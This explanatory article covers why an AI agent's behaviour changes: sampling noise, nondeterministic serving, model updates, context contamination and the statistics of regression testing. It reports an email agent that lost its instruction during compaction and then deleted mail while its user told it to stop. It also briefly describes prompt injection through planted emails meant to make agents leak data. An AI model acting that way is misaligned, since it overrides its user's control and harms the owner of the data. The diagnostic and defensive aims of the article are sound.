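# Random variation, model update or contaminated context: finding out why an AI agent's behaviour changed

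## What can change when an agent starts acting differently?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs repeatedly, letting it use tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Coding agents edit and test programs, support agents look up orders and issue refunds, and email agents read an inbox and write replies. Sooner or later an agent does something its user has never seen it do, or does a familiar job worse. The cause can be chance, a changed model or text the agent read while working. The people who build agents also have trouble telling these causes apart. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who watch a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and "have no idea why it changed".

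### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the probability spreads across tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent handling a refund. The agent has four possible next steps, each treated as a single token for simplicity: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. With the same scores, the probability of a lookup rises to 87 percent at a temperature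 of 0.5. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 45 percent, and the probability of a denial rises to 8 percent.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, about one run in five escalates a case that most runs would begin by looking up, even though nothing is wrong. As the temperature approaches zero, the software in principle always picks the top-scoring token, but hosted models still vary a little at that setting because of how providers' computers do the arithmetic. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026.

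The drawn token joins the text and the model scores the vocabulary again, repeating until the output is complete. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model once more. This second loop is why a stray token matters. In a chatbot, a different draw often means different wording. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a data agent, a few different tokens turn a query for active customers into a query for active and pending ones, and everything the agent reads afterwards follows from that query. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) traces the same effect in coding agents, where one differing token shifts all the later probabilities until two runs that began identically end in opposite outcomes.

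### The parts of the system

A model's weights are the numbers that determine which scores it computes for a given text. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model runs. The serving stack is the hardware, software, routing and settings a provider uses to run the model. An endpoint is the named address where the provider offers the model.

An agent's model, or the system that serves it, can change while the model name in the customer's code stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company, which makes ChatGPT, put a new snapshot (a saved version of a model) behind the name `chat-latest` on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. In February, OpenAI reworked the serving stack for GPT-5.2 so that the model ran about 40 percent faster, without changing its weights.

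The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its history. The term isn't used consistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which executes the loop, from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "harness" means everything except the model. The wide sense is more useful for diagnosis, since an outsider rarely sees where one layer ends. Because the harness in this sense also affects behaviour, two products built on the same model can behave quite differently, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of harness and model together.

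That leaves the context: all the text the model receives at one step. The model itself remembers nothing between calls. As *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) explains, a chatbot seems to remember because the application stores the dialogue and sends the relevant parts back with each request. An agent's harness does the same on a larger scale, and assembles the context from many places:

- standing instructions from the provider, the developer of the product and the user
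- descriptions of the available tools
- the history of the task, often with the model's own earlier reasoning
- files, web pages, emails and other material that tools return
- notes that the agent or its user saved in earlier sessions

The user may have typed only one sentence of the text an agent receives, and may be unable to see the rest. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version for each current model, but these versions cover only some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic revises these prompts from time to time, and the revisions do not reach developers who call the model directly through the API, the interface for programs. People using the same model through an app and through the API therefore start from different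 text.

### Behaviour as a draw

Put together, the parts give a compact description of what an agent does at any one step:

$$\text{action} \sim P(\text{action} \mid \text{context},\ \text{weights},\ \text{serving settings})$$

The sign ∼ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". *Demystifying the oracle* writes a chatbot's answer in nearly this form, as a draw given the history, the question and the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal add that the output is fully determined if one also fixes the state of the random number generator and the exact numerical conditions. Users of a hosted model control neither, so for them the output is still a random draw.

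If an agent acts differently than it did last week, its weights, serving settings and context may all be the same, and the new action may just be another draw from the same distribution. This is sampling noise, which includes the small numerical effects of serving as well as the random choice of tokens. Otherwise, either the weights or serving settings have changed, or the context has. We can group weights and serving settings together because users of a hosted model mostly can't see either.

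The word "drift" can refer to variation between identical requests or to progressive change over time, and an agent can show a lot of one without any of the other. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non‑deterministic drift in large language models*, calls the first "baseline behavioural drift" and the second "behavioural drift".

Two more explanations lie outside the formula. The environment can change, meaning the websites, tools, files and tests that the agent acts on. On October 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, the page-fetching tool in its Claude Managed Agents service stopped opening any address that had not already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An agent that used to follow links out of attached documents would from then on have got an error, with the same weights and the same instructions. (The code that parses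 a model's output into an action belongs here as well, since it can turn the same text into a different deed.)

The grader can also change. Experts disagree about whether a research summary is complete, and a language model used as a grader can give different verdicts on the same work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A grader judging by the customer's interests would have passed it. If a team switches between these two kinds of grader, the agent's recorded results change even though it behaves the same way.

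### Contaminated context

Context contamination occurs when text is added to an agent's context or missing from it, the person judging the agent doesn't know, and the difference changes what the agent does. Whether something counts as contamination therefore depends on who is judging. For example, a line in a system prompt can be contamination for a user who can't see it, but not for the engineer who wrote it.

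Prompt injection is the hostile kind of context contamination. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by inserting malicious instructions into the conversation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to answer overnight email, and a message from an attacker gets the agent to send out the user's bank statements.

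Most of the other kinds need no attacker. Text can become outdated. *When Context Changes* (2026) studies a setting in which a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, both statements remain in the history, and a model may still answer with the old one. Providers can also add instructions that users never see. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist material in July 2025, the company traced the episode to an update in code upstream of the bot. Wccftech describes the update as faulty instructions, and xAI called it "independent of the underlying language model".

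Text can also go missing. A model can take in only so much at once, so harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had told an email agent running on the OpenClaw harness to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent began clearing out mail and kept going while she typed messages telling it to stop. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

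The diagnosis was uncertain even in this case. Another user suggested that leftover instructions to "be proactive" were to blame. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed one. The cause could therefore have been either text that had vanished or text that had stayed, and both explanations involve a change of context.

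### What changed, and then who changed it

The explanations stay distinct only if each cause is consistently classified by what changed, and then by who changed it. When a provider edits a system prompt, the context has changed and the provider changed it, even if every user calls the result a new model. The common term "silent update", for an unannounced change behind an unchanged model name, identifies who acted but not whether they changed the weights, the serving stack or the instructions.

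Complaints in March and April 2026 that Claude's answers had got worse show why the order matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its own products. One lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works before answering. Another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. The third added a system prompt line that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. By the rule, the first is a change of settings and the other two are changes of context. The provider made all three without changing the model's weights.

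Users pay for a product rather than a set of weights, and for them it had got worse. The rule doesn't dispute this. But somebody who took "the model has changed" literally and tested the model through the API would have found no change because, according to Anthropic, the API was unaffected.

One change can also cause another. When the fetching tool returns its new error message, the message enters the context, so the agent acts on different text at the next step. It is sensible to name the earliest change, which here is the tool. Sometimes a single action changes two things at once. If a user moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to most other Claude models, Anthropic's API drops Fable's reasoning and the request still succeeds. The new model has different weights and a shorter history, and either could explain a difference in its behaviour.

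### An email assistant forwards an attachment

Suppose an assistant has sorted a company's mail and drafted replies for months. One Monday it sends a signed contract to an outside address, for the first time as far as anyone knows. The operator kept logs and can replay the case by running the agent again from the recorded context, with the mail tool disconnected so that nothing is sent. The operator can also replay contexts from last month. The results should differ depending on whether the cause was random variation, a model update or contaminated context.

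| What changed | Replaying Monday's context | Replaying last month's contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: another draw | The agent forwards the contract in some runs, probably few | Forwards are as rare as they were last month |
| Weights or serving settings | More forwards than the old snapshot produces from the same text | Forwards turn up in cases that used to pass without one |
| Context | More forwards than usual, until the operator removes the planted text or restores the lost instruction | No difference from last month |
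| Environment | The agent writes the same kind of tool call as ever | The same calls as before; the difference appears only when today's mail tool executes them |
| Judge | Forwards at the usual rate | The usual rate again, and the old logs contain forwards that nobody flagged |

An example for the environment row is an update to the mail tool that makes an ordinary "reply" copy in an outside address and include the original attachments. The agent still issues the same reply command as before.

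The fact that an agent has never made a particular mistake before is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. If the assistant has a 1 percent chance of wrongly forwarding each email, the chance of at least one wrongful forward in 200 emails is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent, and the first one will look like a change. A few replays can easily miss the problem, because at that rate ten replays will all come out clean about 90 percent of the time.

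A planted instruction does not make the act certain either. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which people tried to make an OpenClaw assistant leak a secret by sending it email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with explicit rules against obeying emailed commands, and nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. So Monday's context could contain an attacker's text and still lead the agent to forward the email in only, say, five of a hundred replays. If the rate without the text is close to zero, the text is the reason there was any real chance of a forward, and random sampling only determined which run it happened in. An operator who looked only at the low rate with the text present would mistakenly attribute the incident to chance.

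## How much does an unchanged agent vary from run to run?

Before interpreting a replay, an operator needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. An unchanged coding agent's average score over hundreds of tasks typically moves by a few percentage points between runs. But on a single long task, the same agent can score zero on one attempt and earn most of the points on the next. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results repeatable, and in the largest study of coding agents it didn't reduce the variation.

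### Why temperature zero doesn't make a model repeatable

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 1.23 and four copies of 0.004. If the machine starts with 1.23, each addition gives 1.234, which rounds back to 1.23. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and the total rounds to 1.25. A rival token with a score of 1.24 would win only in the first case. Most tokens win by too much for this to matter, but a long output contains many near-ties, and one changed token is enough to make two runs diverge.

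It is less obvious why the order differs between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that one common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that generate text normally contain no step where the finishing order matters.

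He's explanation is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size varies with how busy the server is. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user knows or controls what everybody else is sending.

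To see how much this matters, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (its weights can be downloaded by anyone), to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

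Changes in wording between runs often don't change the substance of the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero under three levels of server load. Varying the load alone changed the text of the responses to 790 problems but the final answer to only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Rewording is riskier for an agent, because a reworded sentence can be followed by a different tool call.

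Batch size is one of several conditions that affect the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* obtained identical results only with the same type of chip, software versions, number format for the weights and split of the model across chips. Yuan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduces the rounding error by storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

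Customers of a hosted model can't set any of this. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the results repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs. This worst case is far larger than the effect of load in the maths test.

### What batch-invariant serving fixes

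Batch-invariant serving makes a request's output independent of the other requests in its batch. By late 2026, people who ran their own models could switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta option in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, that works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The Ascend edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* covers some Huawei chips. SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode. The option also works above temperature zero. If the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, even a randomly drawn answer comes out the same each time.

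Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones. In He's first test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with batch-invariant kernels. Improving one kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests shared a server with one that had to be repeatable. All eleven had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic serving was used mostly for debugging and verification at the time.

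Newer methods of making output repeatable slow the model down much less. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast kernels and stops the batch from influencing which one runs. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 percent on two small Qwen models. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models, partly so that training and serving would match bit for bit, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. The slowdown is therefore becoming a weaker reason for providers not to offer repeatable output.

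With perfectly repeatable runs, any difference in a replay would prove that something had changed. But repeatability is guaranteed only within one deployment and for exactly the same input. A new timestamp in the system prompt or a reordered search result can still change what the agent does. A repeatable replay also doesn't show how typical an action was. An operator still has to run the email assistant with many different seeds to find out whether it forwards contracts in 1 percent of such cases or in 50 percent.

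### Sixty thousand coding runs

The largest measurement of this variation in agents is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix so that automated tests pass. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent working on a task.

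The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
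| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored anywhere from 31.6 to 37.0 percent, so someone who ran it once before an update and once after could see a five-point change that the update didn't cause. Run-to-run variation in this study can't explain much larger changes, such as the almost 30 points Devstral-2 lost when it moved from nano-agent to R2E-Gym.

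Temperature zero didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but each figure comes from only ten runs, so those increases could be due to chance. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's score in R2E-Gym from 34.4 to 19.2 percent. An operator who sets the temperature to zero for a cleaner test may therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one that misbehaved.

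The runs typically split within the first 1 percent of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at zero. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature zero to change how the web framework Django steps through pages of results. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the model decided to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it went straight to a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

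Both harnesses kept the entire history in the context. Many commercial agents compact the history into a summary, and differences between summaries could add further variation between runs. The study leaves this to future work.

### Solved once, or solved every time

A single success rate hides how often the agent would succeed again on the same task. Two measures bring this out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With $k = 1$ they are the same number, the ordinary success rate. If an agent tries each of $N$ tasks $m$ times and solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of them, the estimates are:

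$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\sum_i \binom{m-c_i}{k}}{N\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\sum_i \binom{c_i}{k}}{N\binom{m}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $m$. Suppose the agent solved a task in six of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten. Only four attempts failed, so every choice of five includes at least one success, and the task counts as 1 towards pass@5. Only six of the 252 choices are all successes, so the task counts as 6/252, or about 0.02, towards pass^5.

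DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. In a typical set of five attempts, the agent failed every time on 47.1 percent of the tasks, succeeded every time on 15.5 percent, and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4 percent.

The benchmark total moved by only a few points because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks mostly cancelled out. A user who gives the agent one job doesn't get that averaging. If the job is among the 37.4 percent, the agent may well do it on Monday and fail on Tuesday even though nothing has changed.

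The same figures show how much tasks differ in difficulty for the agent. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88 percent and pass^5 about 0.5 percent. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The stronger combination of Devstral-2 and nano-agent had a smaller share of tasks that it solved in some runs but not others, with a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent.

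### Separating hard tasks from an inconsistent agent

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge the reliability of measurements, puts a number on this difference. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply it to agents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. An ICC near 1 means that the task almost completely determines whether the agent succeeds, while an ICC near 0 means that repeated attempts at one task vary about as much as attempts at different tasks.

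Mustahsan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6 percent and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2 percent and an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

For someone trying to work out whether an agent has changed, that conclusion is misleading. The ICC is a share of the total variance, and GPT-4o had little variance to share out because it failed nearly every time. For results that are simply right or wrong, the total variance is roughly $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, and the chance that two attempts at the same question disagree is twice $\sigma_w^2$. By that calculation, two attempts by GPT-4o disagreed about 9 percent of the time and two by GPT-5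 about 18 percent. The better agent had the higher ICC and was still about twice as likely to give a different result on a second try. (This level has only 26 questions, so the exact figures are rough.)

Inconsistent grading also adds to $\sigma_w^2$. In this study, a language model graded the answers, and any attempt that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow network could make the agent seem inconsistent.

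*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much a measuring tool can distort this kind of analysis. Żatuchin collected 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages and used software to score how positive or negative each answer was. He then estimated how much of the variation in scores went with each factor (the variance components). The language of the question accounted for 26.49 percent and the brand for only 1.46 percent.

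Without the English answers, language fell to 5.07 percent and brand rose to 2.23 percent. The software had rated 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative, but only 77 of the 11,313 in other languages. Of the eight languages, only English appeared in the software's documented training data for judging sentiment. The chatbots may have been harsher in English, or the software may have been worse at detecting criticism in the other languages. The scores alone don't show which. A team that changed its scoring software could face the same problem with an agent.

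### Newer agents on longer jobs

The 60,000 coding runs all used open-weight models well below the frontier, and the tests of server load also used open-weight models. There is less evidence on frontier agents, but it supports the same conclusion. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office jobs in real business software, most of them more than 100 steps long. Agents earn points for the parts of each job they complete, and the researchers reset the software to the same starting state before every run.

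When handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 of 28 points in one run and 19 in another. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80, 70 and 10 percent in its three runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 percent twice and then 70. Shi and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they are weak evidence of how much scores typically vary. Across the four models they tested repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts at each job raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt, which is a better guide to the typical spread.

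Long jobs give small differences more chances to grow. An agent that opens an unhelpful form early may spend 50 steps on it and have too few left to finish. Shi and colleagues started every run from the same state, which rules out leftover data as a cause of the differences. But pages may still load at different speeds, and the machine may have more or less memory to spare, so their claim that the environment can't explain the differences goes a little too far.

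### When the machine affects the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power available. The strictest setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

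Fewer crashes explain only part of the difference. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1 percent with three times the resources, but the success rate barely moved, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. When resources were raised further, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline raised scores by only 1.54 points.

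This effect comes from running the agent on a different machine, not from sampling noise. But someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two apart, and the effect adds to the ordinary spread between runs. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

Its engineers have also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured the effect. If they are right, an agent with a strict time limit could do worse at busy times even though its weights and instructions stayed the same.

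## How can a regression test tell a real change from noise?

Suppose an agent passed 70 of 100 test runs last month and 62 of 100 this week. It may have got worse, but an unchanged agent would show a gap of at least 8 points, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. To detect a real drop of this size reliably, a team needs about 550 runs from each period. Better test design reduces the number of runs needed, and careless design can make random variation look like a real change.

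### The arithmetic of an 8-point drop

Each run either passes or fails. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}+\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. The observed difference of 0.08 is about 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.96 that teams usually require before reporting a change. When the agent is unchanged, 5 percent of tests still exceed that threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 5-point improvement to a 21-point drop, so these data don't show that the agent is unchanged either.

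The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change that really happened. To detect a drop of size $\delta$, each side needs this many runs:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5 percent level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. A drop from 70 to 62 percent gives 547 runs. With only 100 runs on each side the power is about 22 percent, so the test would miss nearly four out of five drops of this size. Because $\delta$ is squared, small drops quickly become expensive to detect:

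| True change in pass rate | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | about 350 |
| 70% to 62% | about 550 |
| 70% to 65% | about 1,370 |
| 70% to 67% | about 3,760 |
| 70% to 69% | about 33,300 |

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so a comparison with 550 runs on each side would cost $5,500 to $16,500.

### Comparing task by task

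These formulas are standard in other sciences, but people who tested language models were slow to use them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for the field at a time when most question-and-answer scores appeared without error bars. He recommends giving both versions the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad d_i = s_{1,i}-s_{2,i}$$

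where $s_{1,i}$ and $s_{2,i}$ are the two scores on task $i$. Suppose the 100 runs were 100 different tasks, attempted once in each period. Fourteen went from pass to fail and six from fail to pass. The difference is still 8 points, but its standard error falls from 6.7 points to 4.4, and the difference is now 1.8 standard errors. That is still short of 1.96, but the number of tasks needed for 80 percent power falls from about 550 to about 240.

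The saving is larger when the task determines the result and smaller when luck does. If an agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks, pairing single runs can remove at most a third of the variance. The rest comes from luck within each task, which more runs per task will reduce. With $K$ runs of each task by each version, the number of tasks needed is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

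Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between runs of the same task. In an example of Miller's with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. (Miller gives 7.5 for the last figure, but he takes $\omega^2$ to be 1/9 where his assumptions imply 1/12.)

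Repeated runs can't replace a variety of tasks. If a team runs ten tasks ten times each and those tasks happen to be unusually hard, all 100 results will understate the agent's general ability. The effective number of runs is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between tasks. At a correlation of 0.6, the 100 runs measure general ability about as precisely as 16 runs on 16 different tasks.

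If the team only wants to know whether the agent has changed on those ten tasks, the tasks' difficulty cancels out and the repeated runs count as separate draws. This comparison is often enough for diagnosis, but the team can't use it to claim that the agent has become worse at the job as a whole.

Questions that share a text cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without that adjustment.

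A regression test can also mistake differences between users for a change in the agent. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) studied 8,537 turns by 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent that their team operates. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as the failure rate. Both halves had used the same agent, so every alarm was false. A test that treated each turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98 percent of the splits, compared with the roughly 28 percent expected from seven independent tests with the same cutoff. The rate was higher because a few heavy users can shift the result for a whole half. When Ren and Ahn treated each user as a unit and recalibrated the cutoffs, false alarms fell to 4.5 percent.

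### Acts that almost never happen

Pass rates are of little use for an act like the email assistant's forwarding of a contract, which ought to happen almost never. Suppose an operator replays the case 60 times and sees no forward. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 60 clean runs is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

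$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 5 percent after 60 clean runs, according to an approximation called the rule of three. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

Comparing two low rates is even harder. If the old snapshot forwards the contract in none of 60 runs and the new one does so in five of 60, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, narrowly missing the 5 percent level. Telling a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate with 80 percent power takes about 2,300 runs of each snapshot.

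Microsoft's *Track quality over time* advises teams to treat a failure as noise if it appears once and never repeats. This is reasonable when the failure is a clumsy sentence, but risky when the agent has wrongly forwarded a contract, because a rare fault can easily fail to recur in the next 60 runs.

### Checking every day

The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A team that runs a test every day for 30 days has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Retesting each time a new result arrives also makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a standard test to a rolling window of scores from an automatic grader, repeating it after every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms went off before it occurred.

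Sequential tests allow a team to look after every run. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets against the claim that the agent still passes 70 percent of the time. The team starts with a stake of 1. To bet on a fall to 62 percent, it multiplies the stake by 0.38/0.30, or 1.27, after each failure, and by 0.62/0.70, or 0.89, after each pass. If the agent is unchanged, these gains and losses balance on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20:

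$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha$$

The team can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time, while keeping the false-alarm rate below 5 percent. Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), this limit also holds when an auditor chooses the next test case based on earlier results.

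If the true pass rate has fallen to 62 percent, the stake takes about 200 runs on average to reach 20. This calculation assumes that the old rate was exactly 70 percent, but the estimate from last month's 100 runs has a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points.

An older method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, adds a lower limit at which the team can stop and declare the agent sound. Bhardwaj applies it to agents. Take a required pass rate of 90 percent, a drop to 80 percent as the change to detect, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power. Twenty passes in a row are enough to clear the agent, and five failures in a row are enough to report a regression. An ordinary test against the same threshold takes about 100 runs. By Wald's formula, the sequential test averages about 54, whether the agent is sound or has regressed. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the regressed case,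 but the formula he prints doesn't produce that figure.)

In his own trials with short tasks in online shopping, customer support and coding, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100 and cut the average cost of a check from 29 cents to 6. Every run passed, which is the cheapest case for this method. The test will usually need more runs if the agent's true pass rate lies between the two rates being tested.

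### Building a suite for agents

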